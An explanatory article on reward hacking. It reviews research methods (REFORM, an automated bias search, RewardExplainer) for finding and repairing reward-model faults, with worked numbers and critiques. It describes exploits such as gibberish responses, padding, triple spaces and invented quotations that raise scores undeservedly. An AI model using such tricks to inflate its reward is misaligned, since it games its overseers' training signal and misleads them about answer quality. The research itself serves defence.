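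Even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The rate was higher for models from the same company, and it rose with accuracy even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. These results come from answering questions, not scoring responses, but they suggest that a better second reward model may also share more of the target's blind spots.

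Policies do find the faults that evaluators share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgements of several language models and checked its answers to school mathematics problems. Late in training, the combined reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. In an audit by Afrin and Shihab, a panel of four reward models reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. (They measured error against another learned model, whose own noise looks exactly like a fault shared by the whole panel, so the true number may be higher.)

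The second reward model is unnecessary if the attacker's text is guaranteed to be worthless. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) use a fixed random table to replace every token, the unit of text that a language model writes, before the target scores the response. The attacker trains on the target's score alone. Against the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, the scrambled responses averaged 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers from GPT-5, and all 800 scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Strings of random tokens averaged −3.4, so strangeness alone doesn't produce a high score. Because the text is nonsense whatever its score, this search can expose a fault that every reward model shares, but not a bias toward lists or flattery, which only readable text can exploit.

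## REFORM, a reward model that guides the search for its own failures

Adv-RM trains its attackers by reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) present in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, searches for failures without reinforcement learning. A language model writes a response one token at a time, and at each step the target reward model's score helps determine the next token. REFORM looks for both bad answers that score high and good answers that score low. A later version of the paper, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026), adds a larger reward model to the experiments.

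### Choosing one token

A response counts as a failure if it clearly belongs to one class, preferred or non-preferred, and its score contradicts that class. To find a good answer that scores low, Pathmanathan and Huang start from a policy that already writes like the preferred responses. At each step they take the policy's five most probable next tokens and choose the token $t$ with the smallest value of

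$$r(x, [y_{<i}, t]) - \alpha \log \pi(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $r$ is the reward model's score for that text with $t$ added, and $\pi$ is the policy's probability for $t$. The first term favours tokens that lower the score. The second penalizes improbable tokens, which should keep the text fluent, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. (The 2025 paper prints a plus sign, which would favour improbable tokens. The later version has the minus sign.)

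The paper illustrates the idea with a user who asks how to make a bomb. Suppose the policy has begun its refusal with "It's". These numbers are invented, with $\alpha = 1$ and each word treated as one token:

| Next word | Probability | Score with this word | Value to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 0.60 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| illegal | 0.25 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| DANGEROUS | 0.05 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The search picks "DANGEROUS". The response is still a refusal, but it scores 3.5 points lower than with the ordinary spelling. With $\alpha = 2$, the values would be 3.0, 4.6 and 4.5, and the search would pick "dangerous".

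To find a bad answer that scores high, REFORM uses a second policy trained on the same preference data with the labels swapped. The search then picks the token with the largest value of $r + \alpha \log \pi$.

The reward model learned from complete responses, so its score for half a sentence is a rough guide to the final score. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate scorer for unfinished text. Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model's raw score and admit that this is theoretically imperfect. Even trained scorers can prefer poor continuations, according to *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025). In REFORM, inaccurate partial scores mainly waste attempts, because the reward model scores each finished response before it can enter the training data.

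The code in the paper's appendix doesn't follow the formula and omits the weight $\alpha$. It converts the five scores into probabilities, adds them to a flattened version of the policy's probabilities, converts the sums into probabilities and samples a token from them. If the conversion works as the comments and settings indicate, a token to which the policy gives a 99% probability has only about a 35% chance of being selected when all five candidates score equally. The other four may be misspellings or stray word fragments, which could explain why so many of the published examples are garbled. One refusal contains "CybeaR AttaCK", and another contains "bad rabbbiath".

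### From influential pairs to new training data

The search needs five scores for every token, or up to 2,560 for a response of 512 tokens. To save time, Pathmanathan and Huang search only on the prompts of the "most influential" 5% of training pairs. They define these as the pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, where the chosen response beats the rejected one by the widest margin. They justify this with their earlier research on corrupted preference data, which found that low-loss pairs strongly affect what a reward model learns.

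"Influential" is a slightly odd word for these pairs. A pair with a gap of 5 has a loss of 0.007 and a gradient less than 1% of the maximum, so any strong influence must come from earlier in training. The weak-learner argument gives a different reason to look at them, since a very confident judgement may rest on a shortcut. But the paper doesn't compare this selection with a random 5%, and the selection skips prompts where the reward model scores the two responses similarly.

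For each selected prompt, the search generates one supposedly good answer and one supposedly bad one. It keeps the good answer if it scores below the original rejected response, and the bad answer if it scores above the original chosen response. It then pairs each kept answer with the response it was compared with, and labels the pair according to whether the answer was supposed to be good or bad.

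One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The chosen response suggests glitter or confetti and scores 3.2, while the rejected response suggests dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins and scores 0.7. The search produces a rambling refusal that scores −3.6. The new pair treats the refusal as the chosen response and keeps the cat litter response as the rejected one. The reward model initially scores the refusal 4.3 points below the cat litter response, so the pair has a loss of 4.3 and a large gradient.

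Pathmanathan and Huang report 42,537 training pairs before the new ones are added and 46,790 after for one dataset, and 73,907 and 81,297 for the other. Both increases are 10%, or two new pairs for every selected one. Every search would have to succeed to produce that many, but the researchers say that some fail, so the larger figures are probably upper limits.

REFORM then trains a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs together. Fine-tuning the existing model on the new pairs alone reduced its accuracy on one dataset from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely above chance. Adding a penalty for changes to the model's internal representation raised accuracy only to 52.32%.

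### What the experiments measured

Both datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and BeaverTails (a collection of questions and answers on harmful topics), concern safety. The researchers built reward models on Mistral 7B and, in the later version, also on Qwen 2.5 14B.

They compared REFORM's search with two simpler methods, in which a language model either changes a response at random or changes one named attribute, such as clarity or verbosity. In the later version, they describe this as a comparison at equal budget. Each method got one attempt per test response, but each REFORM attempt takes thousands of reward model scores, while the other methods need only a single request to a larger model.

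REFORM was better than the other methods at finding good answers that score low. It found bad answers that score high about as well as the other methods did, including those that start from named attributes. Considering ten or more candidate tokens instead of five turned up more of these bad answers but made the text less readable.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the attribute method instructs the model to make a preferred response *worse* than the rejected one, or a rejected response *better* than the preferred one. If the model complies and the reward model reverses its ranking, the reward model is right, but the failure rate formula still counts this as a failure. The researchers rated separately whether responses had kept their class, but they don't report how many responses both kept their class and reversed the reward model's ranking.

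To test the repaired reward models, Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama 3 70B alter the preferred responses in 512 test pairs per dataset by padding them, or by capitalizing, repeating or misspelling harmful words. They measured the relative fall in the share of pairs where the reward model scored the preferred response higher. The later version reports that retraining improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average, though robustness to capitals got slightly worse. The 2025 paper also reports better robustness than RRM, which used borrowed responses to expand the training set eightfold.

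On unaltered pairs, accuracy with Mistral fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the Anthropic data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. These drops amount to three and nine fewer correct answers out of 512, which could easily be due to chance.

Some individual scores improved a great deal. The original reward model gave −19.6 to a plain factual answer to "What is crack cocaine?", and the repaired one gives it 6.1. But the paper's three examples of altered test responses show a problem that the robustness figures hide. (The paper labels the second set of scores "Rejected Reward", but they appear to come from the repaired reward model.)

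| Alteration of the preferred response | Original model: unaltered | Original model: altered | Repaired model: unaltered | Repaired model: altered | Repaired model: rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 4.6 | −15.4 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Harmful words in capitals | 1.7 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Harmful words repeated | 3.3 | −8.4 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 2.8 |

With padding and repetition, the altered response again scores above the rejected one, so the test counts both as successes. But both altered responses now score *higher* than the originals. The repeated words come from an answer that explains how to attack a bank's computers, and repeating them raises the score by about 5 points. The original reward model penalized these alterations far too much, but it didn't reward them. Two examples are too few to tell how common this is. The test also altered only preferred responses,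 so it doesn't measure whether padding now helps bad answers.

Responses were about as readable as before, and Gemini rated them as equally or slightly less harmful, both when policies were trained with the repaired reward models and when those models picked the best of 16 responses. A reward model that tolerates garbled or padded text might produce policies that write it, but Pathmanathan and Huang reply that training keeps the policy close to its starting model, so this won't happen if the starting model doesn't write such text. I find this only partly reassuring. Even a starting model that only occasionally pads or repeats itself is enough to cause the problem, because reinforcement learning makes whatever the reward model overrates more common, as the earlier example of lists showed.

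### Does a good answer stay good?

REFORM doesn't need a list of attributes, but its labels depend on the assumption that each response stays in its class. Only the choice of policy and the limit of five candidate tokens support that assumption. The filter compares scores and does not check the class. Gemini checked whether responses had kept their class when the researchers evaluated the search, but it did not screen the training data. The policy can also be an ordinary language model steered by the reward model, and then the class depends on the scores that the search is supposed to test.

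The search also makes its own assumption less likely to hold. A score is the response's true quality plus the reward model's error, so a token can lower the score by making the response worse or by making the reward model underrate it. Suppose that, among the responses the policy could write, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. A response that scores 5 points below average will then, on average, be 4 points worse in quality and underrated by 1 point. The more accurate the reward model, the more of its apparent failures are bad answers. Adv-RM's second reward model partly protects against this, but REFORM has no protection.

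Safety data make the assumption more plausible, because a badly written refusal is still a refusal. Several of the published failures look genuine. For an English request for help selling LSD to a police officer, the Qwen reward model gave −0.6 to a refusal written in Chinese and 1.2 to an answer with detailed tips. It also gave 4.2 to a misspelled response that explained how to humiliate one's partner and suggested physical abuse, but only 0.5 to a response that advised against humiliating them.

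The shampoo refusal is more doubtful because it is garbled and turns down a harmless question. A low score may be correct, and a reader could reasonably prefer either response in the new pair. Another of the Chinese refusals breaks down into repetitions of the word for "ring" but still counts as a good answer. A wrong label does considerable damage, because the filter keeps only pairs that the reward model ranks opposite to their labels, and those have large losses.

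The label "preferred" means only that a response beat its partner, so preferred responses don't really form a class, either. In one BeaverTails-style example, both responses explain how to steal personal data. In helpfulness data, both responses may be decent, and a newly written answer has no known rank relative to either. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the generated responses, which would solve the problem but would require more annotation.

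### How far the search can go

The policy writes what the paper calls "variants" from the prompt, not by editing training responses, so they can be very different from anything in the preference data, as the Chinese refusals probably are. The prompts, however, all come from the training set, and each token must be among the policy's five most probable, so the search can't find an exploit that begins with an improbable phrase. It also can't find one that lowers the score for several tokens and raises it only at the end, unless the random draws happen to produce it. Adv-RM's attacker learns from scores for whole responses, so it can learn to lower the score early in order to raise it by the end.

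The robustness test doesn't show how much this matters, because three of its four alterations are of the same kinds as the failures Pathmanathan and Huang found, which they describe as verbose, misspelled or full of capitals. They don't claim that REFORM protects against every failure, and they point out that it finds examples but not the reasons behind them. Someone still has to compare the responses to work out whether a refusal scored low because of its language, length or spelling.

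## Searching for biases that can be stated in words

Adv-RM and REFORM search for individual responses, while *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for descriptions of biases. A language model proposes features in plain English, such as "triple spaces between words", and each is tested to see whether the reward model scores responses higher for having it. People can read these descriptions and test them again on new prompts. The method doesn't need a list of biases, but it can find only features that one language model can describe and another can add to a response.

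### Two conditions for a bias

Take a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and let $y_A$ be the same response after an edit that adds feature $A$. The search measures two quantities:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_A) - r(x, y)\big], \qquad J(A) = P(\text{judge prefers } y_A \text{ to } y)$$

A feature $A$ is a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average ($R(A) > 0$) but an LLM judge, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it ($J(A) < 0.5$). The first condition alone would also count merits, such as correcting an error, which should raise the score. The second alone would also count faults that the reward model already penalizes.

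Wang and colleagues also describe a definition that needs no edits, based on comparing the average score of responses with the feature to the average of those without it. They don't use it because sampled responses hardly ever contain a rare feature.

The two conditions together exclude some spurious features. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points, and the judge had no preference. The higher score is undeserved because the phrase doesn't make the answer better, but the definition excludes the phrase because it doesn't make the answer worse either. A policy could still learn to end every answer that way.

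### How the search works

Wang and colleagues searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. They wrote 20 topics by hand, including Python debugging, the meaning of dreams and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and generated prompts for each. Six open language models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

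A language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that might explain the order. The researchers reverse the scores first, so features that appear to go with *low* scores really go with high ones. They do this to make the model look for faults in the high-scoring answers, because given the true scores it might mostly propose merits. They then remove near-duplicate descriptions and start the search with 64 per topic.

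To test a description, another language model edits existing answers to add the feature. It is instructed to change as little as possible and to leave mistakes and harmful content alone. The reward model scores the edited answers, and the search drops up to 40% of the descriptions, choosing those with the smallest gains. The judge compares the two versions only after this step, because calls to the judge are the main cost. The search then drops up to 30% of the remaining descriptions, choosing those with the highest judge win rates.

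From the rest, it selects 16 using both measures at once. It prefers descriptions on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other description has both a larger score gain and a lower judge win rate. Three candidates from the topic of political opinions show what this allows. These are averages over later tests on new data:

| Added feature | Score gain | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A "What would change my view" sentence | 2.26 | 45% |
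| An opening claim to be objective and unbiased | 1.27 | 39% |
| Triple spaces between words | 1.16 | 2% |

None of the three beats another on both measures, so all of them would be on the frontier. Ranking by score gain alone would put the triple spaces last, although they are by far the clearest fault.

In the next round, a language model writes four variations of each surviving description, with access to that description's history and to the other survivors. The 64 new descriptions compete with the 16 old ones on fresh prompts. After five rounds, the search has tried about 320 descriptions and keeps up to ten for validation.

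The search uses one editing model. Validation and the final test add two more, so that a quirk of one editor isn't mistaken for a bias of the reward model. The three editing models are GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

### Seventeen candidates

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows eight of the candidates, with one figure for each editing model, always in the same order:

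| Topic | Added feature | Score gains | Judge win rates (%) | Both significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2, 2, 2 | Yes |
| Made-up events | Quotation from a named official, with no source | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18, 14, 8 | Yes |
| AI consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 12, 11, 12 | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 21, 26, 17 | Yes |
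| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 32, 55, 11 | Yes |
| Unethical behaviour | Mistakes that get people caught | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 23, 57, 21 | Yes |
| Python debugging | "Hope this helps!" at the end | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 50, 50, 50 | No |
| TikTok ideas | Long paragraphs in place of short lines | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 33, 18, 27 | No |

The significance test checks whether an effect is present with at least two of the three editors. It doubles the second-smallest of the three p-values, then multiplies the result by 17 because there were 17 candidates. The final value must be below 0.01, so the second-smallest p-value must be below about 0.0003.

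However, the researchers apply the test to the reward model and the judge separately, so different pairs of editors can satisfy the two conditions. This happened with the encouragement to gather evidence. With the second editor, the score rose by 2.08, but the judge slightly preferred the edited version. With the third, the judge strongly preferred the original, but the score didn't rise. Only the first editor made changes that raised the score and that the judge disliked. The same is true of the mistakes that get people caught. For the other eight significant candidates, at least two editors met both conditions.

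Some of these features would be hard to think of in advance. In one example, a user asks how to get into a sold-out concert without a ticket, and the original answer is "I can't fulfill that request." The edited version still refuses, but it adds that people get discovered through nervous behaviour and mismatched identification, which is effectively advice on how to avoid being caught.

### Triple spaces

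The description "triple spaces between words" was the last in a line of four generations. None of the sampled answers the researchers checked had this spacing, so the first step is very unlikely to have picked it up directly from the data. The search had to reach it by varying descriptions that already raised the score.

This is also the cleanest finding, because the edit is mechanical and leaves the words unchanged. The three editors produced nearly identical distributions of score changes. The judge preferred the spaced-out version in 2% of pairs.

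Wang and colleagues then tested the same edit on all 20 topics. The effect depends heavily on the question:

| Topic | Change in score from triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Confirming a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| AI consciousness | +2.31 |
| Political opinions | +1.39 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| High school mathematics | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 |
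| Drafting a workplace email | −3.68 |

The score rose on 13 topics and fell on 7. The average change over all 20 is only 0.07 points, so an audit that pooled the topics would probably have concluded that spacing doesn't affect the score. The search revealed the bias by treating each topic separately. The reward model does not favor triple spaces in general, and the other candidate biases may not hold generally either, since the search found each of them on one topic.

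### Invented details

The made-up events topic consists of plausible questions about things that never happened or that a language model can't check. In one example, a user asks whether a newspaper corrected an election poll online but not in print. The original answer declines to give information about specific articles. The edited answer adds that the paper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", said, "That's false." Invented quotations like this one raised the score by 1.1 to 1.3 points.

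In a separate study, the researchers looked at hallucinated content in general. They told the editing models to keep each answer's length and tone and not to change whether it refused or complied. Adding invented details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the answer with those details in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a 93% probability that people would prefer the answer with invented details.

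This finding matters more in practice than the one about spacing. Language models already invent details, so a policy in training would produce plenty of answers for the reward model to overrate. Without the instruction about refusals, an editor could have added details by turning a refusal into an attempt to answer, and the higher score might then have reflected a preference for helpfulness.

### More rounds or more guesses?

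A simpler search would propose many descriptions at once and keep the best. Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each used 320 descriptions in total. One had five rounds with four variations per survivor, another had three rounds with eight variations per survivor, and the third tested all 320 in a single round.

They scored each run by the size of the biases that passed validation, with a deduction for descriptions that resembled one another. The five-round run scored highest, followed by the three-round run. Only six of the 20 topics produced results to compare.

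*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* uses only one run per setting because of the cost, and it acknowledges that firm conclusions would need more runs. Its ICML abstract says that iteration outperforms a flat search. Its ICLR abstract claims only that iteration "provides benefits", which is about as much as single runs can support.

The reason for the advantage is also uncertain. A description that survives several rounds has done well on several sets of prompts, whereas the flat search picks its winners using one set of 32. With 320 candidates, some will do well on 32 prompts by luck and then fail validation. The longer runs may therefore have done better partly because they retested their candidates, not only because they produced better ideas. Still, the triple spaces show that variation can reach a feature the samples don't contain.

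### Planting biases to see what the search misses

A search that finds 10 biases doesn't show how many it missed. To estimate this, Wang and colleagues planted biases of their own and checked whether the first step, which proposes descriptions, would identify them. They chose three features that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists.

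For this test, one reward model played both roles. Let $A$ be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The scores for the two roles were

$$r_1 = r + bA + \varepsilon_1, \qquad r_2 = r - bA + \varepsilon_2$$

where $b$ is the strength of the planted bias and each $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The first role likes the feature and the second dislikes it, as the definition requires. The noise represents everything else that affects a score.

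For the "Sure" opening, the language model often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bias. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may be proposing features it already associates with likely faults, as well as features that separate high scores from low ones. All three planted biases are among the most familiar, so a language model could name them with little help from the scores. A planted bias that nobody has written about, such as credit for sentences of exactly nine words, would be a harder and more informative test.

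The share of answers with the feature mattered much more. The model was most likely to find the planted bias when many answers had the feature and many didn't. If every answer contains a list, lists can't explain why some answers score higher, and if hardly any do, the model may never see one. For example, if 2% of all answers have the feature and the model reads eight at a time, the chance that at least one of the eight has it is about 15%.

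The first step seldom proposes a feature that is rare in the samples. The researchers ran only ten trials for each condition, so the margins of error are wide, but the result is what one would expect from the procedure. They conclude that the search probably hasn't missed any obvious and widespread bias of this reward model, but that it probably hasn't found everything, since it produced nothing on 13 of the 20 topics.

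Missing rare features is a serious problem, because reinforcement learning can make them common. Variation over several rounds may catch some of them, but the test with planted biases covered only the first step, so it doesn't measure how many. Sampling answers from a policy already trained against the reward model would also make rare exploits more frequent.

### What else changes in an edit

The editing models could cause some of the measured effects. Long paragraphs in answers about TikTok raised the score by 6.37 points with one editor and 0.27 with another. Both editors worked from the same description, so the first must have changed something else that the reward model rewards, or made a much larger change. The final test caught this case because it used three editors.

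It can't catch a side effect that all three share. Many of the original answers in the published examples are bare refusals. "I can't help with that." has five words, and adding "If this is causing you distress, consider speaking with a mental health professional." makes it more than three times as long. The editors had instructions to keep the length about the same, which is impossible when adding a sentence to a five-word answer. The reward model may be rewarding the advice, or it may score almost anything above a bare refusal. Adding an equally long but irrelevant sentence would help distinguish the two explanations.

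In one check by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 mini rated more than 95% of each editor's changes 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the intended feature. In another, a different language model had to guess the feature from an original and its edit, and 93% of its guesses were essentially right. However, GPT-5 mini was one of the three editors, so it rated some of its own edits. A rater can also miss a small change in wording that the reward model rewards.

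Reber and colleagues rewrite answers twice to cancel such side effects, but Wang and colleagues rewrite them only once to save money. They justify this by showing that most of the original answers lacked the feature, so there was usually nothing to remove. However, a single rewrite still leaves the side effects in place.

### Who decides that a feature is bad?

Wang and colleagues point out that the same procedure works for any two models, and finds features that one favors and the other disfavors, even if neither model is better overall. The search therefore finds disagreements between Skywork-V2-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and calling them biases of the reward model assumes that the judge, Claude, is right.

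Hardly anyone would object to calling a preference for triple spaces or invented quotations a bias. But the search also counts the reward model's preference for answers to unethical requests that add a short checklist for reporting the behaviour to the police. Some readers would find such a checklist preachy, and others would find it responsible. The same goes for suggesting professional help to someone who believes that aircraft are spraying chemicals on the population.

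Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. The search discards any bias that the judge shares with the reward model, just as Adv-RM misses faults that its two reward models share. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models strongly preferred lists, links, bold text and emojis. A search that used such a judge would have trouble finding those biases.

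A search can also target judges. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a loop that adds known biases to test data, collects the judge's explanations of its wrong verdicts, and uses a second model to look for new biases in those explanations. The loop adds those that pass validation to the list for the next round. This could reveal some of a judge's faults before anyone relies on it, but the second model may also miss some kinds of bias.

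### Will a policy ever get there?

A reward model can overrate a kind of text that no policy ever writes, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The formula for the ideal policy shows how much this depends on the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gain of 1.2 for triple spaces multiplies the odds of writing them by $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. If the starting model would write such an answer once in a million attempts, the ideal policy does so 14% of the time, but if the starting rate is once in a trillion, it practically never does. Real training is even less likely to find the exploit, because it learns only from answers that the policy produces.

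Other findings don't depend on such luck, because the feature already appears in ordinary answers. In the conspiracy topic, 6% of the sampled answers suggested professional help. If a starting model did so equally often, a gain of 2.8 would raise the share to about 51% even with $\beta = 1$. The share of ordinary answers that already have a feature is therefore a useful guide to which biases need attention first.

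Wang and colleagues didn't check their findings by training a policy against the reward model, and they didn't try to remove the biases they found. Describing a bias in words makes removal easier to attempt, because the instruction that added the feature for the test can also add it to rejected responses for training. *RewardExplainer* takes this step with the mechanisms it discovers.

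## RewardExplainer, from discovered biases to retraining

*RewardExplainer* searches for biases that can be stated in words, then retrains the reward model on what it finds. The researchers train a small language model, the *explainer*, to describe why a particular reward model scored one response above another. Each description, which they call a *mechanism*, covers a single behaviour, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

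### Learning to explain a score gap

The explainer reads a prompt, the higher-scored response and the lower-scored one, and writes a few mechanisms. It learns to do this in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o writes mechanisms for 4,825 response pairs, and the explainer (a model with 4 to 12 billion parameters) learns to imitate them. GPT-4o's mechanisms are only plausible guesses, because it has access to the texts but not to what happens inside the reward model.

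The second stage tests such guesses against the reward model. The explainer makes four attempts at each of 4,000 pairs. Another language model then adds each proposed mechanism to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. A mechanism is a two-way success if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the explainer proposed that the higher-scored response answers directly before giving context. Putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the lower-scored response raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct answer later in the higher-scored response lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

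For each pair, the successful mechanisms form a preferred set $M^+$, and an equal number of the others form a rejected set $M^-$. The explainer then trains on these sets with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. With $x$ standing for the prompt and both responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(M^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(M^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(M^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(M^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

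Here $\pi$ is the explainer in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the explainer after the first stage. The loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of $M^+$ and halves that of $M^-$, the bracketed term equals $\ln 4$, and with the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

The researchers tested the explainers on 300 new response pairs, using a different editing model from the one used in training. The table shows two-way success in percent for the explainer with 4 billion parameters:

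| Reward model | GPT-4o's mechanisms | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (8B) | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helps, though more than half of the mechanisms still fail. The test is also lenient because it counts any change in the right direction, however small. If irrelevant edits raised or lowered the score at random, a quarter of them would pass.

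Training the explainer took about three and a half hours on one GPU, excluding calls to commercial language models. That is a small fraction of the time Adv-RM's attackers needed.

A two-way success shows that a behaviour affects the score, but not whether it should. Answering directly is a merit. Showing the steps of a solution is usually good practice too, but it can raise the score of a wrong answer. For the equation $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, whose solution is $v = -1$, RM-Mistral gave 4.8 to a worked solution that ends with $v = 24$ and 2.4 to a bare "v = 4". Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.6.

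### From a disagreement to a training pair

The researchers use human preferences to separate biases from merits. They take 50 response pairs and keep a mechanism only if it passes the two-way test and comes from a pair where the reward model and the human label disagree. GPT-5.5 then merges similar mechanisms and filters out those it doesn't classify as biases.

The human labels address a problem Bharadwaj and colleagues had when they penalized lists, which their reward models favored about as much as people did. A feature that people and the reward model favor equally is less likely to explain a disagreement between them. But the labels are noisy and few. If RM-Mistral agreed with people on three quarters of the 50 pairs, its whole list of biases would be based on about a dozen disagreements.

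The paper illustrates the six mechanisms on that list with a user whose model used to be 68% accurate. After an update, the user expects about 70%, varying by 2 points between runs, and asks what performance to expect. The original answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Mechanism | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the point in other words |
| Polished prestige style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
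| Contextual mirroring | First restates the earlier 68% and the expected improvement |
| Scope broadening | Mentions precision and recall as related measures |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can" with "should" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Claims "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate |

Contextual mirroring illustrates the whole process. The coffee example and the chosen answer about accuracy are invented. Suppose a user describes a week of bad sleep and asks whether to give up coffee. People prefer an answer that advises drinking no coffee after noon, but the reward model scores it 1.0 and gives 1.8 to a vaguer answer that first retells the user's week. The explainer's proposed mechanism is that the second answer scores higher because it restates the user's situation. Adding a restatement to the first answer raises its score to 1.5, and removing it from the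 second lowers that score to 1.3, so the mechanism passes. GPT-5.5 then groups it with similar mechanisms and classifies it as a bias.

For the repair, the researchers draw 500 pairs for each mechanism from the Skywork preference data. For example, one pair might have the prompt about accuracy, with "Around 70%, and a single run may come out 2 points higher or lower." as the chosen answer and the original answer from the paper as the rejected one. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer so that it opens with "Given the previous 68% accuracy and the expected improvement after the update", and the chosen answer stays the same.

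A second call to GPT-4o then compares the two answers. The pair enters the training data only if the chosen answer is still better and only the rewritten answer contains the mechanism. This filter could throw out the example, because the chosen answer also repeats a detail from the prompt, the 2 points, which is what makes it good. After this check and a limit on length, 775 of RM-Mistral's 3,000 candidate pairs remain.

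The filter has a side effect. In every pair that survives, the mechanism goes with the losing answer, so the reward model can lower its loss by penalizing the mechanism outright instead of ignoring it. The researchers mix in an equal number of ordinary pairs, which may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose that in 33 of 100 ordinary pairs only one response restates the user's details, and that it wins 20 times and loses 13. Adding 100 repair pairs, spread evenly over six mechanisms, brings about 17 more losses. A reward model that could detect only this feature would go from a bonus of $\ln(20/13) \approx 0.43$ to a penalty of $\ln(30/20) \approx 0.41$. (A real one can also use the content, which is better in the chosen answers.)

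Penalizing assertive decisiveness and quantified uncertainty outright would be risky, because firm wording and stated margins of error improve responses to some prompts.

### Results against ordinary retraining

The researchers repaired three reward models, running the discovery step separately for each. As a control, they retrained each original model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. RewardHackBench and Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, whose test is called JudgeBiasBench, measure resistance to flawed or biased answers. JudgeBench measures general ability. These are the accuracies in percent:

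| Reward model | Version | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Control | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Repaired | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | Original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Control | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Repaired | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 | Original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Control | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
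| | Repaired | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

RM-Mistral gained 8.5 points on RewardHackBench after the repair, but a control trained on ordinary data gained 6.0, so the discovered mechanisms account for the other 2.5. On JudgeBiasBench, they account for 4.4 of the 5.5 points gained. The repaired Skywork model beat its control by only 0.4 and 0.3 points on the two tests and scored 1.2 points lower than the control in general ability.

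The control also involves some debiasing. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that the Skywork data include OffsetBias, a collection made to counter biases in evaluators. This may partly explain why ordinary retraining helped the two older reward models so much. The Skywork reward model comes from the team that compiled the data, so it may have had less to gain from them.

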